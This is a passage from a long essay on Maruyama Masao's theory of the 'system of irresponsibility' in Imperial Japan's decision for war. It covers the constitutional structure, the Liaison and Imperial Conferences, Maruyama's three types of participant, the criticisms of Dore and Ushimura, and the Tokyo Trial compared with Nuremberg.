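# The System of Irresponsibility in Imperial Japanese Decision-Making

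## Who was meant to decide in Imperial Japan

The political scientist Maruyama Masao (1914–1996) coined the term "system of irresponsibility" for the way Imperial Japan governed itself before and during the Pacific War. He meant a political order in which every office-holder could say that the decision was not his. The small group involved consisted of the emperor and his court advisers, the ministers, the chiefs of the army and navy staffs, and the officers who drafted papers for them. Between 1931 and 1941 they took Japan from the seizure of Manchuria to war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Historians still disagree about which of them, if any, chose that war.

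The disagreement starts from the fact that many of Japan's leaders in 1941 doubted it could win a long war against the United States, yet all of them assented to one. On 12 October, the prime minister, Prince Konoe Fumimaro, called four ministers to his house in Tokyo to discuss the negotiations with Washington and whether to go to war. According to the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records (JACAR), the foreign minister, Toyoda Teijirō, told them that an agreement was still possible, and the war minister, General Tōjō Hideki, opposed him. The meeting ended without a decision. Konoe's cabinet resigned four days later, and Tōjō succeeded him as prime minister. On 1 December, a conference before the emperor approved war, and nobody there spoke against it.

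### From Manchuria to the surrender

In September 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, Japan's garrison in southern Manchuria, blew up a stretch of railway, blamed Chinese soldiers and overran the region. The cabinet in Tokyo went along. In March 1933 Japan announced that it would leave the League of Nations. In February 1936 young army officers murdered several leading statesmen in a failed coup, and in July 1937 a skirmish near Beijing grew into full-scale war with China. Japan joined Germany and Italy in the Tripartite Pact in September 1940. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, one of the Japanese Monographs, a series of histories that former Japanese officers compiled for the American occupation, gives a day-by-day chronology of 1941. The United States and Britain froze Japanese assets on 26 July, as Japan prepared to occupy southern Indochina, and an American embargo on fuel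 followed on 1 August. Tōjō formed his cabinet on 18 October, the carriers sailed for Hawaii on 26 November, and they struck Pearl Harbor on 7 December (8 December in Tokyo). After the defeats at Midway and Guadalcanal, the high command drew in its defensive line in September 1943. Tōjō fell in July 1944, after the loss of Saipan. Japan surrendered in August 1945, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war.

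### The emperor, the ministers and the premier

These men held offices that dated from the constitution of 1889. Article 4 made the emperor head of the empire, "combining in himself the rights of sovereignty", and Article 3 called him "sacred and inviolable" (in the translation the Constitute Project publishes as *Japan 1889 Historical*). Itō Hirobumi, the statesman who led the drafting, explained in his *Commentaries on the Constitution of the Empire of Japan* that the emperor ought to respect the law, but that the law "has no power to hold Him accountable to it". Itō wanted one person to hold all the powers of the state because he thought a divided will was as ruinous in a government as in a man. But in practice, governments expected the emperor to sanction what his advisers brought him. Much therefore depended on who the advisers were and whether they had to agree with one another first.

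On civil matters, the ministers of state advised the emperor. Under Article 55, each minister gave his own advice and was responsible for it. The constitution did not provide for a cabinet. In his chapter on *The Ministers of State and the Privy Council*, Itō explained that ministers were "severally" responsible for their departments, and that the premier had no control over his colleagues' posts because the emperor had appointed them just as he had appointed the premier. Itō deliberately avoided joint responsibility because he feared it would make the cabinet the tool of a party and lead it to overrule the throne.

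The prime minister originally had more power. An 1885 ordinance let him direct policy and supervise every part of the administration, according to *Establishment of the Cabinet System* by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. The ordinance that replaced it in December 1889 still required him to keep the ministries united but gave him much less power to do so. The same office's *Cabinet System under the Constitution of the Empire of Japan* describes him under the new ordinance as only first among equals.

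The premier could not dismiss a minister, and because cabinets acted unanimously, he could not outvote one either. If a minister held out and refused to resign, the whole cabinet had to go. Konoe used this rule to remove his foreign minister, Matsuoka Yōsuke, in July 1941. He resigned with all his colleagues on the 16th and returned two days later with a new cabinet that excluded Matsuoka. The army and navy could use the rule more effectively, because their ministers were serving officers whom the services themselves nominated, and no cabinet could exist without them. In July 1940 the war minister, General Hata Shunroku, resigned, the army put forward no successor, and the cabinet of Admiral Yonai Mitsumasa fell. According to a palace diary cited in Sheldon's *Japanese Aggression and the Emperor, 1931–1941, from Contemporary Diaries*, the emperor told Hata that he regretted the affair but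 that "it shed light on where the responsibility lay". Hata, who knew that the emperor meant the army, wept. It had taken the collapse of a cabinet to make the army's responsibility this clear.

### The general staffs

Article 11, a single sentence, gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy. The services derived from it the doctrine that command was a separate branch of government. Under this doctrine of "supreme command", the emperor commanded the forces on the advice of two general staffs, outside the cabinet's control. The chiefs of staff reported directly to the throne, and Sheldon remarks that they used the concept to bypass the cabinet at will. Each year the two staffs drew up operations plans against the United States, Russia and China. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*, another of the Japanese Monographs, they agreed the plans between themselves and obtained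 the emperor's sanction before even the war and navy ministers received them.

The army and navy staffs also did not form one command. Japan set up an Imperial General Headquarters in November 1937 to run the war in China, but the new body announced that it would leave the division between high command and government unchanged, according to a cable from the American ambassador, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1937). Its army and navy sections worked as separate equals. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Japanese Policy and Strategy Mid War* (1959) gives an example from Rabaul, the major base in the South Pacific. The commander of the Combined Fleet could give orders to the admiral there but not to the general, who took his instructions from the army section in Tokyo. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff also bargained with one another, but the president could settle a deadlock.

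Even the chiefs did not always control their own staffs. Sheldon quotes Yuasa Kurahei, the emperor's chief political adviser at court, who complained to the army's deputy chief of staff in February 1939 that colonels and lieutenant-colonels made the decisions and forced them on the minister and the chief.

The Naval Institute's article stresses how quickly the high command could still act and revise its plans, with December 1941 as its main example. But no one below the throne could overrule both services and the cabinet.

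### What the elder statesmen had supplied

For the first decades under the constitution, the genrō, or elder statesmen, did this work without holding any office for it. They were a handful of leaders of the new regime that took power in 1868, including Itō and Yamagata Aritomo, who built the conscript army and served twice as premier. The genrō chose prime ministers and recommended them to the emperor, and they sat in the councils that decided on war with Russia in 1904 and on peace the following year. A general who resented a cabinet's decision would have had to defy Yamagata, the founder of his own army. The gaps in the constitution mattered less while the men who had drafted it, and their friends, led both the civilian government and the military.

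They left no successors of equal standing. Itō died in 1909 and Yamagata in 1922, and from 1924 only Saionji Kinmochi remained, a court noble with no following in the army. By 1940 he was past ninety. Sheldon notes that no one at court told him of the negotiations for the Tripartite Pact, which he opposed, and that he learned of them about ten days late from his secretary. Kido Kōichi, who became Lord Keeper of the Privy Seal in June 1940, took over more and more of Saionji's functions. Saionji died that November.

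A looser circle of former premiers, the senior statesmen, remained. The government invited eight of them to the palace on 29 November 1941 to hear its intentions and give the emperor their opinions. *Appendix No 4* to one of the Japanese Monographs lists Konoe, Yonai and Wakatsuki Reijirō among the eight. The meeting took place two days before the final conference and three days after the fleet had sailed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Surrender Japan* (1955), Konoe and several others met regularly during the war to exchange information and consider the outlook. The senior statesmen could advise, but none of them had Yamagata's hold on the army.

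### The Liaison Conference and the Imperial Conference

The government and the high command tried to fill the gap with the Liaison Conference, a working meeting of cabinet ministers and the heads of the general staffs. It first met on 24 November 1937, a few days after Imperial General Headquarters was created. JACAR's *Glossary Search* describes it as the product of an understanding between the two sides, with no basis in law. It stopped meeting in January 1938, and three successive cabinets did not convene it. Konoe revived it in 1940, and in August 1944 it became the Supreme Council for the Direction of the War.

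The regular members were the premier, the foreign, war and navy ministers, and the two chiefs of staff, and other officials attended when needed. According to JACAR's entry, the deputy chiefs attended in practice, but by 1941 the chiefs themselves came. Konoe's memoir, printed in the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Hearings*, lists both chiefs at a joint conference he called in April. The vice-minister for foreign affairs also attended because Matsuoka was abroad. The meetings became frequent, and Ike's *Japan's Decision for War* (1967) contains translated records of 57 of them.

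An Imperial Conference was a ceremonial meeting before the emperor that confirmed what the Liaison Conference had agreed. Meiji governments had held such meetings on grave questions of foreign policy, and Konoe's first cabinet revived the practice in January 1938. The Liaison Conference members attended, along with the president of the Privy Council (an advisory body to the throne) and other ministers as needed. On 2 July 1941 the Privy Council president, Hara Yoshimichi, asked about a draft policy, and Matsuoka, Tōjō and the army chief of staff, Sugiyama Hajime, answered him. JACAR notes that all three had sat in the Liaison meeting that wrote the draft, which the Imperial Conference then adopted. By custom the emperor said nothing. Kawamura (2016), in *Remembering Pearl Harbor 75 Years Later*, writes that the meeting of 1 December simply formalised a decision for war made a month before.

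A Liaison Conference agreement had no legal force, and the cabinet had to adopt it before any ministry could carry it out. The paper that set Japan's course in November 1941 was drafted by the Liaison Conference on the 1st, then adopted by the cabinet on the 4th and the Imperial Conference on the 5th. But because the members of the Liaison Conference included the men who could bring down the cabinet, its agreements were in practice national policy. The emperor's presence at an Imperial Conference made a decision more solemn, but the leaders could still reopen it when they wished. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents* records that on 6 September an Imperial Conference resolved to complete preparations for war by late October. Six weeks later, the Liaison Conference set that resolution aside and began the study again.

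### Three senses of responsibility

Responsibility for the war can mean at least three things: having helped cause it, having had the authority to choose or refuse it, and having had to answer for it to a superior, a parliament or a court. Often a person has one kind of responsibility without the others. A colonel who drafts a war plan may help cause a war that he has no authority to begin. The emperor held all authority on paper but answered to no one.

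Ministers were accountable, at least to the emperor. Itō held that a minister who gave bad advice could not escape responsibility by pleading the sovereign's order. He also warned against treating a countersignature as the measure of responsibility, because ministers who had joined in the advice without signing deserved blame too. He made an exception to separate responsibility for great questions at home and abroad, on which all the ministers should confer and the cabinet could properly "assume joint responsibility". The irresponsibility of 1941 therefore did not follow directly from the text of 1889. According to an index of conference records from the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE), the court that tried Japan's leaders in Tokyo, each cabinet minister signed every cabinet decision, at the meeting or afterwards.

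Article 55 was hard to enforce against ministers because only the emperor could judge them. The Diet, Japan's parliament, could question them and address the throne. The article did not apply to the chiefs of staff at all, because they were not ministers of state.

Here, the owner of a decision is a person or body that had the authority to choose, did choose, and could be held accountable for the choice. Signing a decision is not enough to make someone its owner, since people may sign what they believe others have already decided.

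### Rival answers

Maruyama argues that authority was so divided, and each office-holder so ready to shift responsibility to another, that no one held responsibility for the decision to go to war.

The Tokyo tribunal held a group of leaders responsible, finding that they had conspired to wage aggressive war. In *Chapter VII* of their judgment, the judges treated the policies of July to October 1940 as a reaffirmation of one that Hirota Kōki's cabinet had adopted in August 1936. A plan would produce such continuity, but ministries that hand the same files from one cabinet to the next would also produce much of it.

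Others name the emperor. The crudest version of this view came from the journalist David Bergamini, whose 1971 book made him virtually the sole instigator of the war. Sheldon reports that specialists unanimously rejected this account and caught Bergamini altering his sources. Wakabayashi's *Emperor Hirohito on Localized Aggression in China* sets out the serious version, in which critics reason that an emperor with enough power to end the war in August 1945 could also have prevented it. The emperor's defenders reply that he personally opposed the war but was powerless to stop it.

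The remaining candidates are Tōjō's cabinet and the chiefs of staff, seen as people who knew the odds and gambled. In the last week of October 1941 they reviewed the prospects in detail. *Appendix No 2* to one of the Japanese Monographs records their conclusions, among them that Germany would probably not make peace with Britain or the Soviet Union soon and that the European war would drag on. A long war in Europe would help Tokyo by tying down Japan's enemies, but the forecast gave no support to anyone counting on a quick German victory. If the leaders went to war knowing the risks, it is not odd that doubters agreed to it, since they thought the war was a poor bet but the alternatives were worse.

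## Maruyama's theory of a state in which no one decided

Maruyama Masao survived the atomic bomb as an army conscript in Hiroshima and returned after the war to his post at the University of Tokyo. *Masao Maruyama's Perspective of Shinto Religion* (Inoue, 2016) quotes a later recollection in which he describes half a year of anguished thought about the emperor. Around February 1946 he wrote "Theory and Psychology of Ultra-Nationalism" for a new magazine, *Sekai*, which printed it in May. He said that writing the essay ended an attachment to Hirohito and the emperor system that he had felt since middle school. He completed the theory with two more essays, in 1949 and 1957.

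### The 1946 essay

Maruyama began by contrasting Japan with the modern European state, which he considered neutral on what truth and justice are, an idea he took from the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt. *Maruyama Masao in the Philippine context* (Abalos-Orendain, 2021) traces this neutrality to the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which forced European kings to justify their rule by keeping public order instead of by claiming divine right. They left belief and morality to private conscience. In Japan, the emperor had kept his spiritual standing while the shogun governed, and after 1868 the new regime gave the emperor both spiritual and political authority. From then on, the state determined what was good as well as what was lawful. Maruyama wrote that the nation's conduct was "not subject to any moral code that supersedes the nation".

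This resembles Thomas Hobbes's doctrine that the sovereign's authority makes the law, but Maruyama sharply distinguished the two in a passage reprinted in *第七回講義*, a Hokkaido University lecture handout. For Hobbes, nothing is right or wrong until the sovereign makes it so by command, so everyone can see that the law is somebody's decision. The Japanese state claimed instead that the emperor already embodied all value, so whatever the state did was good by its nature. An official who believes he is carrying out what is already right does not have to recognize that he is deciding, as Hobbes's sovereign must.

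Maruyama found an example in the trials of prison-camp guards. Nearly all the accused insisted that they had worked to improve conditions for their prisoners. He thought they believed this and were not all lying to save their lives, even though they had also beaten and kicked the prisoners.

In such a state, rank depended more on closeness to the emperor than on a person's function or legal powers. Superiors used the law to control those below them, and Maruyama, who knew barracks life, noted that army regulations grew looser as one went up the ranks. Each branch of the state drew its worth from its own connection to the emperor. Maruyama distinguished the resulting rivalry from feudal sectionalism, in which each lord shuts himself up in his own domain, because an office with direct ties to the highest authority also tries to expand. As proof, he cited the army, which invoked supreme command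 to keep outsiders away from its own business and total war to claim a say in everyone else's. *The Political Philosophy of Maruyama Masao* (Izumi, 2013) points out the paradox that agencies that barely communicated with one another ended up acting like partners in a conspiracy.

Maruyama also described a "transfer of oppression", in which people at each rank made up for pressure from above by bullying those below. He took the idea from the nineteenth-century writer Fukuzawa Yukichi, who compared it to lending money to your western neighbour and collecting it from your eastern one. Army privates had nobody beneath them at home, but in China and the Philippines they had foreign civilians beneath them, and Maruyama explained some of their atrocities this way. He also applied the idea to foreign policy. Japan had been under pressure from the Western powers since the 1850s, and soon after 1868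 some of its leaders wanted to invade Korea and its government sent troops to Taiwan. The idea explains cruelty better than it explains the decision of 1941, because people who pass pressure downwards have no obvious reason to attack a stronger country.

Maruyama argued that even the emperor, at the top where the pressure began, was not free. European absolute monarchs had thrown off their medieval contracts and become creators of order instead of just its defenders. The emperor ruled by inheritance and under the teachings of his ancestors, which the constitution of 1889 claimed merely to restate. Maruyama pictured the nation as a set of circles around the emperor. He wrote that the centre was not a point but an axis running back through endless generations, meaning that the emperor's own authority came from his ancestors.

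Maruyama's best illustration came from Tōjō, who held more power than any prime minister before him. In February 1943 a member of the Diet asked whether the prime minister's power to instruct other ministers amounted to dictatorship. Tōjō replied that he was a humble subject like his questioner, that he shone only in the emperor's light, and that without it he would be no better than a pebble.

Maruyama accepted that soldiers and bureaucrats ran the country, but he distinguished dictatorship as a fact from dictatorship as a state of mind, and he claimed that Japan's rulers lacked that state of mind. He reasoned that people who do not think of themselves as ruling will not think of themselves as responsible. He supposed that the Nazi leaders had known they were deciding on war, but he could so far find nobody in Japan who was aware of having started one. In his view, the country had slid into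 war, pushed by something that nobody could name. This was still largely conjecture in early 1946, before the Tokyo tribunal had opened.

### Accomplished facts, jurisdictions and three types

The phrase "system of irresponsibility" comes from Maruyama's 1949 essay "Thought and Behaviour Patterns of Japan's Wartime Leaders". By then he had the tribunal's record to work from, and many of his examples come from the defendants' testimony, which is disputed evidence.

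The prosecutors had looked for a plan. Maruyama agreed that Japanese imperialism developed in a consistent sequence when viewed from a distance. Stevens's *Arendt and Maruyama* quotes his remark that, viewed closely, it looks like "a vast accumulation of illogical decisions". Men without a common plan could still move in one direction if they kept yielding to the same side, and Maruyama described two habits that made them do so.

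Submission to accomplished facts means going along with something because it has already happened. Maruyama thought this habit came from a mistaken idea of reality. The leaders used "reality" to mean whatever had already come about, and overlooked that they were making more of it every day. A minister could therefore oppose the alliance with Germany until Japan signed it, then support it because it was now national policy.

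Refuge in jurisdiction means declining responsibility for a matter because it lay outside one's office. The constitution made this easy by dividing responsibilities. A foreign minister could correctly say that operations belonged to the staffs, and a chief of staff that the government decided whether to fight.

The habits reinforce each other. A minister keeps quiet about a step while it is another office's business, and by the time its consequences affect his own office, it is an accomplished fact.

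Maruyama ended the essay with three types of participant. He named the first after the portable shrine, the litter on which worshippers carry a god through the streets at a festival. The shrine has the highest standing and lends his authority to what others do, but does not direct them. The official holds legal power. The outlaw has neither authority nor legal power and gets his way by violence. Maruyama argued that the initiative ran upwards, from the outlaw through the official to the shrine, although formal command ran downwards.

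One man can play more than one of these roles or move between them. The outlaw of the essay does not want to govern. He likes to act without responsibility from below, so officials find him easy to use. Stevens notes that the Nazi leaders were largely dropouts, while Japan's leaders were respectable men who turned the work of thugs into official policy. Reviewing the essays in the New Left Review, the British sociologist Ronald Dore chose Tōgō Shigenori, who became foreign minister in October 1941, as typical. Dore remarks that Tōgō hated unpleasantness. When war came, Tōgō called in the American ambassador to hand him a document, and the two had a friendly chat without mentioning its contents.

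### One chain, from the railway to the throne

The Manchurian crisis of 1931 linked all three types. Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishirō, two staff officers of the Kwantung Army, were outlaws in their conduct, though they held commissions. They planned the railway explosion of 18 September and the attack that followed, neither of which Tokyo had authorised. Three days later General Hayashi Senjūrō, who commanded the Japanese army in Korea, sent a brigade across the border to help without the required order from the emperor.

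The officials in the cabinet of Wakatsuki Reijirō came next. They wanted to keep the incident small, but the brigade had already crossed. Ordering it back would have meant confronting the army, which could bring down the cabinet. On 22 September the ministers acknowledged that the troops had moved and agreed to pay for them, even though the move had been an act of insubordination.

The emperor, the "shrine" in Maruyama's terms, sanctioned the crossing after the event, and in January 1932 he issued a rescript praising the Kwantung Army. Anyone who then wanted to punish the plotters would have had to explain why the emperor was wrong to praise them. In September Japan recognised Manchukuo, the state the army had set up in the conquered territory.

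Afterwards the officers could cite the government's approval, the ministers could say that they were asked only after the troops had moved, and the palace could say that the cabinet had agreed. Yet Ishiwara and Itagaki knew exactly what they wanted. They chose to conquer Manchuria without the authority to do so, and the cabinet, which had some authority, only accepted the conquest. No one owned the decision at the start, if owning it requires both making it and having the authority to make it.

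Maruyama's model fits 1931 better than 1941. The carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor sailed on orders from Tokyo, and no insubordinate colonel had forced the government to act that week. The model covers 1941 only if earlier faits accomplis in Manchuria and China had narrowed the leaders' choices so much that they thought war was already settled.

### What "Japanese Thought" added

Maruyama returned to the subject in "Japanese Thought" (1957), which became the title essay of a short book in 1961. There he considered the opposite case, in which far too many people take responsibility. In December 1923 a young radical, Nanba Daisuke, shot at Hirohito, then crown prince and regent, in the Toranomon district of Tokyo, and missed. The cabinet resigned, and the government dismissed the head of the Tokyo police and constables who had guarded the route. Nanba's father gave up his seat in the Diet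 and shut himself in his house. Nanba's home village cancelled its New Year celebrations, and the headmaster of his old primary school resigned.

Maruyama thought that this unlimited responsibility could easily turn into none. The headmaster had not fired the gun and could not have stopped the shooting. If everyone near an event is blamed whatever they did, blame no longer depends on anyone's choices, and a careful minister fares no better than a reckless one.

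Maruyama also tied the theory more closely to the constitution. Ministers "assisted" the emperor, which in practice meant guessing what he wanted and telling him what it was through their advice. The minister could then say he had served the emperor's will, and the emperor could say he had followed his minister's advice. Maruyama argued that a state built like this needed men outside the constitution, such as the genrō, to form a single will.

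Nishimura Minoru's study of Maruyama's ideas on intellectuals, *知識人と「教養」（二）*, treats "Japanese Thought" as a new departure. Maruyama began to shift his focus from the sickness of the emperor system to a "prototype", a lasting pattern in Japanese thinking. He later compared this pattern to a basso ostinato, a bass line that repeats under changing melodies. Abalos-Orendain uses the same image for his own method. The wider theory is harder to test, because a pattern present in every period cannot by itself explain why Japan attacked the United States in 1941 but not in 1921.

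### What has to be true

Maruyama's argument that divided authority could produce a war no one chose depends on several conditions, which he never listed. The simplest is that no one below the throne could decide between war and peace for the whole state, and that the emperor did not make that decision either. The constitutional record supports the first part, but the second is disputed.

Divided authority alone cannot explain a war, because it should produce deadlock when the army, the navy and the cabinet can all block one another. Explaining a war also requires someone who starts things without permission, which is the outlaw's role in the theory, and conditions that make stopping harder than continuing. In Manchuria, the campaign could continue as long as each minister left the army's business alone. To stop it, someone would have had to defy the army, keep the whole cabinet behind him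 and take the blame for a retreat. Under those conditions mistakes accumulate, because each accomplished fact becomes the starting point for the next discussion and shifts it further in the same direction.

The steps must also be so small, or so scattered among offices, that nobody ever faces the whole choice. Evidence could easily overturn this part of the theory. If a group of men with the authority to choose compared war with peace in 1941 and picked war, then they were responsible for it, however unhappy they were about it. The leaders' doubts about victory are therefore weak evidence for Maruyama's theory. Better evidence would be records of participants deferring to a decision that each believed someone else had already made.

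Maruyama's claim is also ambiguous. In 1946 he wrote that no leader felt he had started the war. That could be true even if one of them had, since a man can make a decision and hide it from himself. His 1949 essay, which describes initiative as moving upward, comes closer to the stronger claim that no leader made the decision at all. *Decisionism and Liberal Constitutionalism in Postwar Japan*, an article on Maruyama and Schmitt, attributes to Maruyama the view that a "decision-avoiding" political culture helped fascism to rise. That wording suits the weaker claim, because only someone who has a decision to make can avoid making it.

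### Peers or superiors

Dore found Maruyama's evidence persuasive but doubted his explanation. Maruyama had attributed the missing sense of responsibility to a hierarchy in which each man acted as the agent of someone above him. Dore replied in the New Left Review that the individual was "as much submerged in the group of peers". He compared this to a beehive, where the hive's structure, and not just the queen's presence, makes the worker bees what they are.

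Maruyama's explanation predicts that a clear instruction from a superior should break a deadlock, and that men who have received none should behave more freely among themselves. Dore's predicts that they will conform to their colleagues even when no superior is in the room, because each fears being the one who objects. The Liaison Conference was a meeting of near-equals and did most of its work without the emperor, which favors Dore's explanation. The critic Katō Shūichi leaned the same way in a passage that Abalos-Orendain quotes to support Maruyama. Katō blamed the individual's tendency to merge into the group and the lack of any values that transcended it.

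Maruyama's preface to the English edition thanks Dore for help with the translation, but it doesn't reply to Dore's review, which had not yet appeared when he wrote it. His 1946 essay offers a partial reply. Maruyama knew that regiments, companies and ministries bred fierce loyalty among their members, but he thought they drew their pride from the emperor. On that view, the emperor still explains the loyalty within each group, but not why men from rival services, each with his own access to the throne, should have given way to one another.

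### A Europe to measure Japan against

Critics have also accused Maruyama of measuring Japan against an idealised West. The charge has some basis, because his 1946 essay takes its neutral European state from political theory and its Japanese examples from barracks, camps and committee rooms. It therefore compares Japan's conduct with Europe's principles, and almost any country would look bad in such a comparison. A related complaint is that his history of thought in the Tokugawa period (1603–1868) is an account of his own view of modernity. 弓谷 describes it this way in *丸山思想史における帝国日本*, and cites the historian Koyasu Nobukuni, who called it the exact correlate of Maruyama's philosophy of history.

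In his preface to the English translation, dated Oxford, November 1962, Maruyama admitted that he had studied Japan's pathology more than its healthy functions (丸山, *英译本作者序*, Chinese translation by Wang Liqiu). His generation wanted to know what inside the country had driven it into a disastrous war, and why intellectuals well versed in Western learning had been so powerless to stop it. He expected that foreign readers might suspect the usual self-abasement of Japanese intellectuals, and he replied by quoting Karl Löwith, a German philosopher who had taught in Japan and had contrasted Europe's habit of self-criticism with Japan's self-love.

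Maruyama defended his emphasis on Japanese peculiarities with a medical comparison. Everyone runs a fever now and then, he granted, but a doctor who stops at that observation will write bad prescriptions. He added that by temperament he preferred to look for differences rather than similarities, and that scholarship needs both approaches. He did not apologize for the standard he applied, and called himself a follower of the eighteenth-century Enlightenment who still believed in human progress.

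Maruyama also uses some odd Europeans as ideals in the 1946 essay, including Hobbes, Cesare Borgia and Hermann Göring, who laughs aloud at his trial while the Japanese guards turn pale or weep. Maruyama did not admire Göring's morals. He wanted examples of people who knew they were exercising power, which villains could provide as well as liberals. His choices answer the accusation that he thought the West virtuous. They do not show that Western leaders were more conscious of their decisions, and a few defiant defendants are weak evidence for a claim about a civilisation.

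### Mentality or rules

The last objection is that Maruyama used psychology to explain what institutions had done. Nigel Harris, who reviewed the English edition in *Japanese Politics* (1964), described the essays as attempts to probe "the psychological atmosphere" of Japanese politics, not as finished analyses. Much of what Maruyama attributed to character has a simpler explanation in the rules, since a premier who could not dismiss his war minister would act timidly whatever he believed about the emperor.

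Maruyama replied in the preface that he had never meant to replace the study of institutions and classes. Marxist colleagues were already analysing the emperor system as a structure of class power, and he wanted to widen the inquiry to everyday behaviour and to assumptions people held without noticing. He was also arguing against Japanese who explained the disasters after 1930 as an accident brought on by events abroad, a view they had voiced more and more openly since the Korean War.

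That is a fair defence of the subject he chose, but it doesn't establish how much mentality explains. The genrō are hard for him to account for because they worked under the same constitution and the same cult of the emperor, yet it was fairly clear which of them had decided on war with Russia. A defender could reply that the genrō had a different mentality because they had built the state themselves and knew that people had made it, whereas their successors grew up in it and took it as given.

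The two explanations call for different remedies. If the rules were at fault, the 1947 constitution repaired much of the damage, because it lets the prime minister dismiss any minister. Maruyama did not think the work was finished. According to Izumi, he still saw a passive public and closed-door politics in Japan in the 1950s and 1960s, and he kept arguing for a "spiritual revolution" in which the Japanese would learn to judge and act for themselves.

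## What the war leaders said at the Tokyo Trial

The Tokyo tribunal opened on 3 May 1946 with twenty-eight defendants. Fifteen came from the army and three from the navy. Five were career diplomats, four were other civilian officials, and one, Ōkawa Shūmei, was a writer. Ōkawa slapped Tōjō on the head on the opening day, and the judges excused him as mentally unfit. Matsuoka and Nagano Osami, the navy chief of staff at the time of Pearl Harbor, died before the trial ended.

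Maruyama built his 1949 essay on the shorthand record of what these men and their witnesses said. He borrowed it from Kainō Michitaka, a law professor who had helped defend the defendant General Suzuki Teiichi. The historian Ushimura Kei, Maruyama's sharpest critic on this subject, pointed out in a 2018 lecture at Kokushikan University that no edition of the record was published until 1968, and that until then only people connected with the trial had copies. For almost twenty years, most readers of the essay could not look up what a defendant had said before or after the lines Maruyama quoted.

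The occupation authorities banned criticism of the Tokyo Trial, so attacks on it were hard to find in print. Ushimura's *A Legacy of World War Two* gives the example of the critic Takeyama Michio, who could not publish a 1946 essay arguing that the real defendant was modern civilisation. Maruyama knew that the trial had faults. In December 1948, a month after the verdicts, he joined a round table chaired by Kainō, where the participants were aware of several legal and procedural defects. He still thought the trial record showed how Japan's leaders had behaved.

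### Private doubts and official duties

Several defendants, including Kido, Tōgō and General Koiso Kuniaki, who succeeded Tōjō as premier, told the court they had privately opposed policies they went on to serve. Maruyama saw such answers as examples of submission to accomplished facts, and he saw pleas about the limits of a man's office as refuge in jurisdiction. He described the answers as slippery as eels and vague as mist, and summed up the conduct of the accused as the "dwarfishness" of Japanese fascism.

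Some defence witnesses spoke similarly. One, named Yamamoto, testified about the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, the bloc that Japan proposed to lead in Asia. After he traced one idea of this kind to feelings that arose after 1937 about how to make peace with China, a defence lawyer asked him whether the Sphere's formation and development could "be attributed to any individual or group". Yamamoto replied, "In my consideration it had no connection whatsoever."

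Yamamoto's answer comes close to Maruyama's first pattern, because he described a national policy as something that grew out of a mood, without anyone deciding on it. But the question came from the defence, his own side, which wanted that answer because a policy nobody had decided on could not be the work of conspirators.

The public was ready to think badly of the defendants. Tōjō had shot himself when American soldiers came to arrest him in September 1945, but survived. Ushimura quotes a farmer in Ehime, in western Japan, who wrote that with so many people killed, the men responsible ought to take their own lives for the sake of the dead and their families. By that standard, any leader who lived to testify had already evaded his responsibility.

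### Göring at Nuremberg

Maruyama's harshest judgements depend on a comparison with the Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg. He pointed above all to Göring, who said he must take a hundred per cent of the responsibility for the 1938 annexation of Austria. Maruyama saw in Göring a nihilist's clarity, the attitude of an outlaw who dares to stand by the evil he has done, and found nobody like him among the defendants at Tokyo.

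Göring did say this, as Ushimura agrees, but he said it about Austria. The annexation had met no armed resistance, so it was probably one of the easiest charges for him to accept responsibility for. He was more careful on other matters. When the Nuremberg court asked the defendants for their pleas on 21 November 1945, Göring began to read a prepared statement. The presiding judge stopped him, but the *New York Times* obtained the text and printed it the next day. In it Göring accepted full political responsibility for his own acts and for the orders he had given, but refused responsibility for acts he had not known about and would never have approved, and for things that could not have been avoided.

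The following March, Göring gave evidence about the killing of escaped prisoners of war and denied any part in the order. He said that the order came directly from Hitler and that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, carried it out over Göring's objections.

In his closing speech at Nuremberg, the chief American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, mocked the defendants for blaming others whenever they were pressed. He said they kept naming Hitler, Himmler, Reinhard Heydrich, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, all of whom were dead or missing. However hard the questioning, he said, no defendant had named a living man as guilty. Jackson wondered whether fate had some strange way of killing the guilty and sparing the innocent. As a prosecutor seeking convictions, he had reason to exaggerate, but Göring's testimony about the prisoners fits his description exactly.

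### Ushimura's case against the essay

Ushimura concludes that the German and Japanese defendants had a great deal in common. A German who said that all the power had belonged to Hitler was taking refuge in jurisdiction as much as any Japanese minister. Ushimura also accuses Maruyama of bad faith, saying that he presented only the passages that suited him and manipulated quotations from the record to belittle the Japanese.

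He argued this at length in *Beyond the "Judgment of Civilization"* (published in Japanese in 2001 and in English in 2003). A reviewer for The Japan Times found the point-by-point rebuttal laborious at times, but said its long quotations from the transcripts showed that the Japanese leaders had not shirked responsibility "as comprehensively as Maruyama suggests". By this account, the book disputes how much the leaders evaded responsibility but does not deny that they did. The reviewer also wondered what the point was of proving that these men were no more evasive than the Nazis.

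Maruyama treated the defendants' evasion in court as a symptom of the Japanese system. His theory implies that German leaders, who served under a dictator, should have been less evasive at Nuremberg. If they were just as evasive, the evasion in Tokyo may only show how people behave when a court can hang them, and would be weak evidence for his theory.

The comparison between the Tokyo and Nuremberg defendants was also uneven. Ushimura counts five of the twenty-two men tried at Nuremberg as military men and the other seventeen as Nazi party members or their close associates. More than half of the Tokyo defendants were career army officers, and most of the rest were career officials. People who have spent their lives in ministries are likely to talk about which department a matter belonged to. It would be fairer to compare the Japanese generals with Wilhelm Keitel and Alfred Jodl, the two professional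 German army officers at Nuremberg, than with Göring.

### Before the indictment

Ushimura's best Japanese evidence comes from interrogations before the trial. From January 1946 the prosecutors questioned suspects in Tokyo's Sugamo Prison without defence lawyers present, partly to decide whom to charge.

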